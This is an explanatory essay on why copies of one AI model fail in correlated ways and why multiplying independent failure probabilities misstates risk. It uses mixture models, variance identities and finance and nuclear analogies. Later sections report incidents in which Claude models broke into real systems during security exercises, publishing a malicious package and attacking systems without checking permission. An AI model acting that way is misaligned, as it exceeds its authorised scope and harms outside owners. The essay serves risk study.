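# Correlated choices across many copies of one AI model, and why multiplying independent failure probabilities goes wrong

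## The independent-trial calculation and what it assumes

Companies use large language models to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and a popular model does this in thousands of sessions at once. A common way to estimate the risk of serious harm across all these sessions is to take the chance that one session goes wrong and combine it over all of them, as though each were a separate coin toss. Engineers use the same calculation for machine parts, where it often works well. Sessions of one AI model are a harder case because they all run on the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, so their failures may not be independent.

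### One model, many copies

Those numbers are the model's weights, a very long list that training produces. They then stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. To serve many users, an operator loads the same weights onto many machines and starts a session for each task. Each running session is a copy, or instance, of the model.

Copies differ in their context, which is everything a copy has to work from, including its instructions, task, tools and whatever it has read or written so far. One copy may have a folder of invoices in its context and another a broken piece of software. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, similarly describe an instance as the base model plus a particular stretch of preceding text. They inferred a model's "belief" about a question from the pattern of its answers, and found that this belief shifts as a copy reasons through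 a problem. Two copies that start out alike can therefore end up with different beliefs.

The same request can also produce different results by chance. For a given context, the weights yield a probability for every possible next word. The software draws one word according to those probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the process. Operators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature; at zero, the software takes the most likely word each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a fixed request produces a given behaviour, and found many requests for which the probability was small but above zero. A model may refuse a dangerous question nearly every time and still give a useful answer once in a great many attempts.

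A disposition is a model's lasting tendency to act in a certain way in certain situations. It comes from the weights, so every copy has it. The disposition and the context set the odds, and a random draw settles what happens on one occasion. Sometimes the odds are so lopsided that the draw hardly matters. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read saved web pages about chemicals and list the official hazard codes, ten times for each of nine substances. Seven of the substances carry several codes, and the smallest model failed on 30 of its 70 runs with them. It failed all ten runs on three of these substances and none on the other four, so the overall failure rate of 43% described none of the seven. The researchers had set this model's temperature to zero, so the agreement between runs is not very surprising.

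### The sum itself

Let p be the probability that one copy fails during some period, where "fails" means that it takes a harmful action of a kind specified beforehand. The copy gets through the period without failing with probability 1 − p. If the copies have nothing to do with one another, the probabilities multiply, and all N copies get through with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

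1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 100,000 and N is 10,000, for example, then (1 − p)^N is about 0.905, so the chance of at least one failure is about 9.5%. The expected number of failures, the average over many such periods, is N × p = 0.1. The two figures are close because multiple failures are rare. Exactly one copy fails in about 9% of periods, and two or more fail in under half a percent. At the same p, the chance of at least one failure is 63% with 100,000 copies, and a failure is practically certain with a million.

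Reliability engineers usually calculate the chance of no failure instead. Tunctürk and colleagues did this for a system in which their three models vote on each chemical. At the pessimistic end of their estimates, the system gets 6.2% of substances wrong. At that rate, the probability of getting ten substances in a row right is 0.53, and for eleven it is below one half.

### What has to be true

The formula holds only if every copy has the same p, the analyst knows p, and the outcomes are independent.

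Equal p is false for language models, since the contexts differ, but assuming it has little effect on the calculated chance of at least one failure, as long as the average is right. Jones and colleagues drop the assumption by giving each request its own probability p_i, multiplying the terms (1 − p_i), and subtracting the product from one. Suppose that only 100 of the 10,000 copies in the illustration have contexts in which failure is possible, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The average over all copies is still 1 in 100,000, and the answer is still about 9.5%. Even if only one copy could fail, with a 10% chance, the answer would only rise to 10%.

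The hard part is estimating the average. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in use process billions a day, and that much of the risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities of failure. A small test can easily miss all of them. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) notes that engineers can estimate failure probabilities for mechanical systems from well-catalogued failure times, but mostly lack such records for AI components.

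An analyst who is unsure of p can average over its possible values. The correct way, which Tunctürk and colleagues include in their definition of reliability, is to calculate (1 − p)^N for each possible value and average the results, rather than put the average p into the formula. Suppose p is either zero or 2 in 100,000, with even odds (again an invented case). A copy picked at random still fails with probability 1 in 100,000. This figure, averaged over everything unknown, is the marginal failure probability. But the chance of at least one failure among 10,000 copies is now about 9.1%, slightly less than the 9.5% from the plain formula. The gap, which comes from a lack of independence, is small here but widens as the uncertainty about p grows.

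### Two coins and two programs

Copies fail independently if learning that one failed does not change the probability that another fails. Tosses of two ordinary coins are independent in this sense. Each coin lands heads half the time, however the other lands, so both land heads a quarter of the time.

Now suppose that both coins come from a mint that, with even odds, makes either only two-headed coins or only two-tailed ones. Someone who does not know which kind it makes still gives each coin a one-in-two chance of heads. Different people still toss the coins at different tables, but the chance of two heads is now one half, and seeing the first coin is enough to know how the second will land. The coins' common origin links the results without any signal passing between them.

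Copies of the same program share its bugs, so they can fail together. Suppose two offices each run a copy of an accounting program that miscalculates on 29 February. Each copy fails on one day in every four-year cycle of 1,461 days. If the failures were independent, both copies would fail on the same day about once in 2.1 million days (1,461 × 1,461). In fact, they fail together once every 1,461 days, because whenever one fails the other does too, so the second office is useless as a backup for the first. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail because of one shared cause.

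The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) constantly deals with common-cause failures because reactors depend on duplicate pumps, valves and generators. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) attributes them to a root cause and a "coupling factor" through which that cause reaches several components. The resulting faults can differ and can occur at different times. In one of the document's examples, poor control of maintenance procedures leaves one valve with a wrongly set switch and could leave its twin with badly installed packing, which a check of the twin's switch would not reveal. For copies of an AI model, a flawed disposition is the root cause and the shared weights are the coupling factor. The same disposition might lead one copy to delete a file it should have kept and another, a day later, to misreport its own actions.

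Unlike the accounting program, a language model chooses its words partly at random, but this randomness does not make the copies' failures fully independent. Suppose, as an illustration, that on one day in a thousand a certain kind of message reaches two copies, always both of them, and that their shared disposition then gives each a one-in-two chance of doing harm. Each copy fails on one day in 2,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail together on one day in four million, but they actually do so on one day in 4,000. Once the message has arrived, the two random draws are independent, so multiplying their probabilities (½ × ½) is correct. Multiplying the daily failure rates (1/2,000 × 1/2,000) is wrong because each rate is already an average over days with and without the message, and those days are the same for both copies.

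The product in Jones and colleagues' work is correct when the weights are fixed, the contexts are given and each p_i is known, because separate random draws are then independent. It is wrong when one event changes many contexts at once, or when the analyst doesn't know the probabilities and they depend on a disposition that all copies share. In the invented case where p was either zero or 2 in 100,000, a single observed failure rules out zero and doubles the estimated risk for every other copy.

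### Why the sum is popular

The calculation needs a single number, which a developer can try to estimate by testing copies one at a time, without knowing how the copies are related. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on workplace safety, distinguishes random hardware failures, which come from wear and tear, from systematic faults, which come from design mistakes and appear under particular combinations of inputs or conditions. The calculation suits the large class of random failures. The bearings in a thousand pumps each wear out in their own time, so treating their failures as separate coin tosses is a fair approximation. Software faults are classed as systematic under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, as Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Failures and Failure Classification*. An unwanted disposition in a language model is also systematic, since it doesn't come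 from wear and every new copy starts with it.

Even for hardware, the nuclear industry does not simply multiply individual failure probabilities. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study recognized that dependent failures can defeat redundancy, and the NRC warns that assessments neglecting dependencies may underestimate the risk.

In work on AI, the same reasoning is most explicit when several agents (models that act through tools) do a job together. If five agents work in sequence and each does its part correctly 95% of the time, the standard estimate of the whole chain's reliability is 0.95^5, or about 77%. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) write that every such argument they know of for agent systems multiplies reliabilities on an independence assumption that is "routinely stated and rarely tested". One of the three had made that assumption in an earlier version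 of the same framework. When they tested it, two instances of one model failed together on most of the tasks that either failed.

Whether the error is dangerous depends on the design. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that when every agent in a chain must succeed, the product is too pessimistic if failures tend to coincide, because coinciding failures spoil fewer jobs. When one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes, the product is too optimistic, because a reviewer that runs on the same model as the writer may well miss the same mistakes. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) list this among the main ways such systems fail. They call it "monoculture collapse", meaning that agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. They also warn more generally that combining safe agents does not guarantee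 a safe system.

### A wrong p and a wrong picture of how failures go together

Two objections to the formula are easy to confuse. One is that p is too low, perhaps because the tests were less demanding than real use. If the true value in the first illustration is 1 in 10,000, the expected number of failures is 1 instead of 0.1, and the chance of at least one failure is 63% instead of 9.5%. More and better testing can correct this error.

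Someone else may accept p but object to the multiplication. Expected values add whether or not the failures are related, so the expected number of failures stays at 0.1. But however precisely p is known, the chance of at least one failure could be anything from 1 in 100,000, if the copies all fail together or not at all, to 10%, if no two ever fail in the same period.

Even knowing how often each pair of components succeeds together does not fully determine how often all of them do. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two cases in which each of three agents succeeds 60% of the time and each pair succeeds together 46.5% of the time. All three succeed together 39% of the time in one case and 33% in the other. Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that if an analyst fits a model of dependence that is too optimistic, a standard statistical lower bound computed from it will almost certainly exceed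 the true reliability with enough data, because more data only narrows the estimate around the wrong value.

Adding a safety margin to p, the probability that a single copy fails, is a poor substitute for modeling the dependence between copies. If an analyst worried about shared dispositions doubles p but still multiplies the probabilities as if they were independent, the estimate for isolated failures rises, but the estimated chance that thousands of copies fail together stays practically zero.

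## What a shared disposition does to the number of failures

An analyst can model the dependence by treating the failure rate as one unknown number shared by all copies of the AI model, and multiplying probabilities only after fixing that number. The expected number of failures is the same as under independence, but failures can be far more likely to happen hundreds at once instead of one at a time.

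### One unknown rate

Let θ (the Greek letter theta) be the chance that a copy fails during some period, given the model's actual dispositions and any event that affects all copies in that period. Copies still differ in their tasks and their random draws, and θ averages over those differences. As long as the copies do not influence one another, fixing θ removes the only link between them. The number of failures, K, then behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin, which follows the binomial distribution:

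P(K = k given θ) = C(N, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(N − k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k copies fail. Since nobody knows θ, the analyst calculates this for every value θ could have and averages the results, weighting each value by its probability w(θ):

P(K = k) = Σ w(θ) × C(N, k) × θ^k × (1 − θ)^(N − k)

If θ can lie anywhere in a range, an integral replaces the sum. The marginal failure probability p is the weighted average of θ.

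Statisticians call this a mixture model, and lenders have long used it to model loan defaults. *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022) defines a version in which borrowers default independently once their shared default rate is fixed. The paper also cites an earlier proof that the tail of the distribution of defaults follows the tail of the distribution of the shared rate. So with thousands of copies, the chance of a very large number of failures is roughly the chance that the shared failure rate θ is large.

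### Why a single rate is a natural assumption

Suppose an analyst numbers the copies from 1 to 10,000 in no particular order. The analyst has no reason to think that copies 12 and 4,070 are more likely to be the two that fail than copies 3 and 9,001. Beliefs are called exchangeable when the probability of a set of failures depends only on how many copies fail, not on which ones. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. Coins from the mint that makes only one kind are exchangeable but not independent, because one toss shows how all the others will land.

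Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that anyone with exchangeable beliefs is committed to a mixture model. As David Spiegelhalter explains in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn’t Exist*, such a person must act as if the events were independent, each with the same true but unknown chance, and as if all remaining uncertainty were about that chance. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes these beliefs as mixtures of coin-tossing experiments. An analyst can therefore arrive at θ by accepting that the numbering of the copies carries no information, without starting from a theory of dispositions. If the numbering does carry information, for example because copies 1 to 500 can move money and the rest cannot, the analyst can give each group its own rate and model how the rates are related.

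De Finetti's theorem applies to exchangeable sequences that could go on forever, and it can fail for short ones. If two copies compete for the only administrator password, and whichever gets it will misuse it, the two are interchangeable, but one copy's failure rules out the other's. No mixture can reproduce that, because under a shared rate one copy's failure never makes the other's less likely. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) shows that if k yes-or-no outcomes come from a longer exchangeable sequence of n, some mixture gives the probability of any event to within 4k/n. For 10,000 copies out of a possible ten million sessions, that is 0.4 percentage points, which is too coarse for the small probabilities below. But there is no fixed limit on how many sessions an operator could start from the same weights, and without one the theorem is exact.

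The weights w(θ) can represent either random variation in θ or uncertainty about a fixed θ. In Spiegelhalter's example, he tosses a coin, looks at it and covers it up. The chance of heads is still one half for everyone else, but it now measures their ignorance. A 1-in-1,000 chance that θ is high could mean that some event raises it in one month out of a thousand, or that the model may have had a bad disposition since training and nobody has found out. The arithmetic is the same for a single month. Over 100 months, the chance of at least one bad month is about 9.5% if each month is a fresh draw, but 0.1% if training settled the question, because a bad model would then be bad in all 100 months.

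### Three models with the same average

The following cases use invented numbers. Each has 10,000 copies with a marginal failure probability of 1 in 100,000, so a test of one randomly chosen copy would have the same chance of finding a failure in every case. The cases differ only in how the copies are related.

| | Independent copies | All or none | Rare disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of θ | always 1 in 100,000 | 1 with probability 1 in 100,000, otherwise 0 | 1% with probability 1 in 1,000, otherwise 0 |
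| Expected failures | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 9.5% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Chance of 100 or more failures | about 10^-258 | 10^-5 | about 5 × 10^-4 |

In the all-or-none column, either all 10,000 copies fail or none do. In the rare-disposition column, the model has a 999 in 1,000 chance of being harmless. Otherwise, it has a disposition that makes each copy fail 1% of the time, so about 100 of the 10,000 fail, give or take 20. At least one failure is then practically certain, so the chance of any failure is essentially the chance that the disposition exists, 1 in 1,000. When the disposition exists, at least 100 copies fail slightly more than half the time, so the overall chance of this is about 5 × 10^-4.

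This last figure is half the highest possible. If the probability of 100 or more failures were above 1 in 1,000, the expected number of failures would exceed 0.1, however the failures depended on each other. A copy with the rare disposition still behaves well 99% of the time, so a mass failure does not require the copies to act in unison.

The independent figure of 10^-258 is not worth taking seriously as a real-world probability, because it comes from multiplying a small number by itself a hundred times, and any doubt about independence matters far more. An analyst who kept the independence assumption would have to raise p about 700-fold to get the 5 × 10^-4 in the last column, and would then predict some 70 failures in every period.

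### Why sharing makes any failure less likely

For a fixed p, sharing a flaw reduces the chance of at least one failure. This may look odd in the table, but it holds for every mixture.

For a known θ, the chance of at least one failure is f(θ) = 1 − (1 − θ)^N. This curve rises steeply at first and then flattens out, because once some copy is nearly certain to fail, raising θ further adds little. A curve that bends this way never rises above any of its tangent lines. Taking the tangent at the average rate p gives

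f(θ) ≤ f(p) + f′(p) × (θ − p)

where f′(p) is the slope at p. Now average both sides over the possible values of θ. The average of θ − p is zero, so the last term disappears, leaving

average of f(θ) ≤ f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The left side is the chance of at least one failure when copies share an unknown rate, and the right side is the independent-trial formula. They are equal only if θ is known for certain. An average of 0.1 failures per period can come from one failure in every ten periods or from a hundred failures in one period out of every thousand, and the second pattern leaves many more periods with no failure.

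The curve for the chance of 100 or more failures has a different shape. It stays almost flat near zero until θ approaches 1%, then climbs. The tangent at p = 1 in 100,000 is almost flat and close to zero, and the curve never falls below it, so the same argument works with the inequality reversed. With these numbers, any uncertainty about θ that leaves its average unchanged raises the chance of 100 or more failures.

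The first effect appears in ordinary data when language models make repeated attempts at a problem. The event of interest is then a success rather than a failure, but the formula is the same. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in k attempts as one minus the average of (1 − p)^k over problems of different difficulty. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tested the Pythia family of models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance of having no success yet shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as expected if attempts are independent. Averaged over the problems, it shrank much more slowly, as a power of the number of attempts, because a single attempt almost never succeeded on a few of them.

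The gap between the independent estimate and the actual chance that every attempt fails grows quickly with the number of attempts. Suppose the success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so that the average is one half. Ten independent attempts at that average rate would all fail about once in 1,000 tries (1 in 2^10). Averaging over the possible rates instead gives 1 in 11, and in general 1 in n + 1 for n attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, failures follow a power law like this one exactly when the distribution of success probabilities also follows a power law near zero. Attempts at the same problem share its difficulty much as copies share a disposition, although here the success rate depends on both the model and the problem.

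### A limit that needs no assumption

However the copies' failures depend on one another, the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed N × p. Adding up the copies' separate probabilities counts a period with three failures three times, so the sum is never too low. Bhardwaj and colleagues present this limit in an equivalent form, for the chance that every component succeeds. With 10,000 copies the limit is 10%, slightly above the 9.5% chance if failures were independent.

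An analyst who worries about at least one failure, and whose N × p is small, can drop the independence assumption and report N × p as an upper limit, which is only slightly higher than the estimate that assumes independence. The limit is uninformative once N × p reaches 1, as it would with a million copies at this p. Bhardwaj and colleagues give a smaller example, in which four components each succeed 75% of the time and the guaranteed minimum chance that all four succeed is zero. The limit also depends on an accurate estimate of p.

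### A small correlation with a large effect

The spread of K can be calculated from the pairwise correlation ρ (rho), which is 0 when two copies' outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they are always identical. One copy's outcome, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, has variance p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of N such terms plus a covariance, ρp(1 − p), for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs:

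Var(K) = Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

In a mixture model, ρ is the variance of θ divided by p(1 − p). For the rare disposition this is about 0.01, which would be negligible in a comparison of two copies. With 10,000 copies, the formula multiplies it by 9,999, so the variance of the number of failures is about 10, compared with 0.1 for independent copies. A correlation of 0.0001 would be enough to double the variance. For all-or-none failures, the correlation is 1 and the variance is 1,000.

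When failures are rare, ρ is close to the chance that a second copy fails given that the first one has. Under the rare disposition that chance is 1%, a thousand times the marginal probability. But a given pair still fails together only once in ten million periods, so it is impractical to measure this kind of correlation directly by watching pairs of copies.

The variance still does not determine the chance of mass failure. In a fourth invented case, all 10,000 copies fail together with probability 1 in ten million and otherwise fail independently, each at a rate of 9.9 in a million. As with the rare disposition, the marginal probability is 1 in 100,000 and the correlation is about 0.01. But the chance of at least one failure is 9.4% instead of 0.1%, and the chance of 100 or more is 1 in ten million instead of 5 in 10,000.

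*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) calculates bounds on the number of defaults among 100 interchangeable borrowers that a lender can be 99% sure of not exceeding. If each borrower defaults with probability 1.7% and nothing is known about how the defaults depend on one another, that number can be anywhere from 1 to 100. Fixing the pairwise correlation at one sixth only narrows the range to between 2 and 55. A popular mixture model, in which the borrowers share a default rate drawn from a beta distribution, gives 29, but the default probability and correlation alone give no reason to prefer that model to the alternatives.

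Their results also show that a single percentile can mislead. With a default probability of 0.3%, the highest possible 99th percentile falls from 22 to 7 as the correlation rises from one sixth to five sixths, because stronger correlation concentrates the defaults in events so rare that they mostly lie beyond that percentile. Likewise, an operator of the AI copies can be 99% sure of at most one failure if the copies are independent, and of no failures in either the all-or-none or the rare-disposition case.

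### The harm curve

Whether this is good or bad depends on how total harm grows with K, the number of copies that fail. The harm curve gives the total harm for each value of K, and expected harm is the average of that total, weighted by the probability of each K.

Sometimes the first failure does all the damage, as when one copy publishes the model's weights on the internet and a second copy doing so adds no further harm. Expected harm is then proportional to the chance of at least one failure, which the independent calculation overstates by a factor of about 95 for the rare disposition.

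Other harms need many failures at once. Suppose a company's staff can catch and reverse up to 99 bad payments a day, but 100 would overwhelm them. The independent calculation puts the risk at practically zero, when it might be 5 in 10,000. The threshold matters too. If it is 100 failures, the rare disposition is 50 times as likely as all-or-none failure to reach it. If it is 200, the rare disposition practically never reaches it, and all-or-none failure is the only one of the three still a concern.

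If each failure does the same amount of damage, such as a wrong refund of $50, expected harm is the same in all three cases and only the spread differs. But many real harms probably grow faster than the number of failures. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) point out in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* that economic disruption tends to rise disproportionately as more banks fail together. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, expected harm would be 0.11 for independent copies, about 10 for the rare disposition and 1,000 for all or none.

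Dependence between failures matters less when the number needed to cause harm is close to the number that would normally occur. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a system that needs at least two of its three workers to succeed, where each succeeds 61% of the time. If the workers fail independently, the system fails 33.8% of the time. If their failures are as strongly correlated as those Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, one consistent calculation gives about 37%. The discrepancy is very large when individual failures are rare and many must occur together to cause harm.

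Finance has a close parallel, in which different investors bear different parts of the loss. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) describes two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, that a bank pools and divides into two claims. The junior claim takes the first loss, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior claim fails only if both do. If defaults are independent, the junior claim fails 19% of the time and the senior claim 1%. If the bonds always default together, both claims fail 10% of the time. Correlation leaves the expected loss on the pool unchanged but moves risk from the junior claim to the senior one. An AI operator that is harmed by any failure is like an investor holding the junior claim, and one that is harmed only by mass failure is like an investor holding the senior claim.

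### Is correlation sometimes good news?

Someone who fears a single catastrophic failure should therefore prefer correlated copies to independent ones, if each copy's probability of failure, p, is the same in both cases. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats correlation as an added danger in every case, but its weak point is the assumption that p is the same.

Under the rare disposition, the p of 1 in 100,000 is the product of a 1% failure rate and a 1-in-1,000 chance that the disposition exists, and the second number is largely a judgment. Testing can inform it, though less than the number of tests might suggest. Suppose the analyst is 90% confident in the 1 in 1,000 but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 1 in 10. The chance of at least one failure is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the figure in the table. Nearly all of that comes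 from the second term, the case where the analyst's first estimate was wrong. The chance of 100 or more failures also rises elevenfold, to about 0.6%.

An operator who discovers that failures are correlated also can't assume the old p still holds. The model may have a disposition nobody knew about, which is a reason to raise both p and ρ. The argument that correlation is good news holds the average failure rate fixed, but real evidence of a shared flaw usually changes the estimate of that rate.

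Investors in pooled mortgages faced more frequent defaults than they expected, and the mortgages were more likely to default together because they overlapped in location and age. In a simulation by Coval and colleagues, higher correlation made the junior claim on a pool of 100 bonds more valuable. But when the default probability rose from 5% to 10%, the junior claim's expected payoff fell by 55%, compared with 8% for the middle claim and 0.01% for the most senior. A junior investor who correctly reasoned that correlation helps at a given default rate would still have been among the first to lose money.

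## Why copies of one model tend to make the same choice

In the invented example of a rare disposition, each copy failed 1% of the time. Real dispositions can be so much stronger that, in some situations, nearly every copy of a model does the same thing. This happens because of how a language model chooses an action based on its context.

### One function, many draws

The model's weights compute scores for the possible next words as a fixed function of the context. The software converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next word at random. Copies with identical contexts get the same scores, apart from small rounding differences between machines, so chance enters only when the software draws the word.

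Suppose a copy has two options, A and B, and A's score is higher by d. With the temperature at its standard value of 1, the probability of A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The gap d is the log-odds of A, the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. The table gives the results for 10,000 copies that face this choice in the same context.

| Log-odds of A | Chance that a copy takes A | Copies taking A, out of 10,000 | Chance that two copies agree |
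|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,000, give or take 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 8,808, give or take 32 | 79% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 9,933, give or take 8 | 98.7% |

The random draw strongly affects a copy's choice when the options are nearly tied, and hardly affects it when one is well ahead. A lower temperature makes the leading option more likely, because the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, log-odds of 2 become 4, and the leading option's probability rises from 88% to 98%.

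A real action takes many words. The formula still works if A stands for every continuation that ends in the action and B for all the rest, but researchers then have to estimate d by running the model repeatedly, because the scores for a single word are not enough to calculate it. Early words also become part of the context for later ones, so when two options are nearly tied at the start of a task, two copies can choose differently, and each may then be almost certain to continue the way it started.

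In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network, but a configuration mistake had left a route open to the real internet. The researchers restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, many times from chosen points in its transcript. When restarted just before it committed to publishing a malicious software package, it took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time. Hints that the internet was real barely changed that rate. Telling the model outright, in a single line, that the target was live on the public internet cut the rate for the original route to zero, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

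The researchers also tried a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the most recent item in the context, 40% of the time when it was three turns back, and never when there was no reminder. Three turns of the model's own activity lowered the log-odds of stopping from about 2.2 to −0.4.

### Rare overall, near certain in places

Suppose testers find a harmful act in one of every 1,000 sessions. Two very different hypothetical models could produce that average. In the first, the act has a 0.1% probability in every context, or log-odds of about −6.9. In the second, the act never occurs in 999 of every 1,000 contexts and almost always occurs in the remaining one.

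If each copy gets its context separately, 10,000 copies of either model produce about 10 failures, with almost the same spread, so counting failures does not distinguish the two models. But if every copy gets the same dangerous context, the first model still produces about 10 failures, while the second produces nearly 10,000. Rerunning a failed session would also show the difference, because the first model would fail again once in 1,000 tries and the second nearly every time.

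Statisticians separate the two sources of variation with a standard identity. Let X be 1 if a copy fails and 0 otherwise, and let p_c be the probability of failure in context c. Then

Var(X) = average of p_c(1 − p_c) + variance of p_c

The left term measures noise within a context, and the right term measures differences between contexts. The total is about 0.001 for both invented models, but all of it comes from noise in one model, while nearly all of it comes from differences between contexts in the other.

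A model can make the same choice almost every time in one context and a different choice in another. Anthropic tested several models at decision points taken from three of its incidents and recorded how often each declined to continue. Claude Opus 5 declined every time at one point, almost never at another, and a little under half the time at the third, so its average of about one half describes only one of the three. These figures are a poor guide to what Opus 5 would do from the start of a task, because it was continuing another model's transcript for a single turn. But they show how much one model's choices can vary with context. In a related experiment with Mythos 5, the researchers noted that more samples from the same points would add little precision, because repeated draws from one point are highly correlated.

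There is also some evidence against a model deliberately misbehaving one time in a thousand. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether models can perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Two older models managed it when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a random identifier. In more realistic settings without one, every model's rate fell to zero. The result is little evidence about low probabilities that arise without intention, like those Jones and colleagues measured, but it makes a rare context a more plausible cause of rare misbehavior than a deliberate random choice.

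The same ambiguity affects a single long session. One research model in Anthropic's assessment stopped its attack when it recognized a real company's name. When the researchers restarted it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If each stretch of ten actions carried a new 5.5% chance of stopping, about 68% of copies would have stopped after 200 actions. If 5.5% of copies were inclined to stop and the rest were not, the share that stopped would stay at 5.5% however long the session ran. Anthropic is unsure which is closer to the truth.

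*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reported the same pattern earlier, in repeated attempts at problems. One open model fixed 15.9% of a set of software faults with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250 attempts at each. If every fault had the same 15.9% chance of being fixed on each independent attempt, 250 attempts would have left practically none unfixed, but 44% remained.

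Schaeffer and colleagues traced the slow power-law decline in the share of unsolved problems to differences between problems. After k attempts, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b when x is small, the unsolved share after k attempts is roughly proportional to k^(−b). If b is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the unsolved share. When many copies work separately on one of the hardest problems, almost all of them will fail, even though each makes its own random draws.

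### What lines the copies up

A dangerous context does limited damage if copies encounter it one at a time. Many copies fail together only if something affects them in the same period. Even if the copies never influence each other, the cause can be a disposition that shows up in ordinary work, a trigger that reaches many copies at once, or a change the operator makes to all of them.

Copies of a model can make the same choice without a special trigger if common tasks bring out a disposition they share. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for the fictional target, which had a nearly identical name, in four separate runs of the same exercise. Anthropic found these runs by searching for incidents, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but four unrelated random faults would be unlikely to involve the same company. The model also repeatedly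 failed to consider who owned the system or whether it had permission, and its reasoning raised either question in only 1.5% of reruns when the researchers replayed key moments.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 was a clear case of a shared trigger. It hit about 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis all run the same driving software, and many of them stopped at or near dark junctions and held up traffic until the company suspended the service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in the road for answers.

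Asking for help was harmless, even prudent, when one car at a time met a broken light. An analyst who had measured how often a car gets stuck on ordinary days, and then multiplied those probabilities as if the cars were independent, would have put the chance of a citywide jam at practically zero. Many cars got through without help, but trouble arose because so many requests reached a team of limited size at once.

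Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about power cuts. Such updates are themselves a shared cause, since a bad one would reach every car just as quickly. The same is true for language models when an operator loads new weights or adds a line to the instructions every copy receives.

The effect of such a line depends on how likely the behavior already was in each context. Suppose a new instruction to finish tasks without asking for confirmation raises the log-odds of a harmful shortcut by 3 in every context (an invented figure). Where the log-odds were −10, the probability rises from 0.005% to 0.09%, which few people would notice. Where they were −5, it rises from 0.7% to 12%, and where they were 0, from 50% to 95%. A test that covered only the safest contexts would miss most of the change.

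### How often the same failure recurs

How systematic are the failures of current models? Hardly at all on hard tasks, according to one influential line of work. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the resulting error into two parts. Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average:

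error = bias² + variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every run makes the same mistake and 1 if the mistakes have nothing in common.

Suppose the outcome is yes-or-no, such as whether a program passes one automated check, and runs fail with probability p. The average squared error is then p, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so the variance's share of the error is 1 − p. Over many checks, this share equals the chance that a second run passes a check that the first run failed. That is close to the quantity needed to analyze correlated copies, at least for copies in the same context.

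The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about the model's own attitudes to safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family. In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. When Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length, the longer half was considerably more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

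They conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, there is somewhat less reason to fear that all copies will do the same harmful thing.

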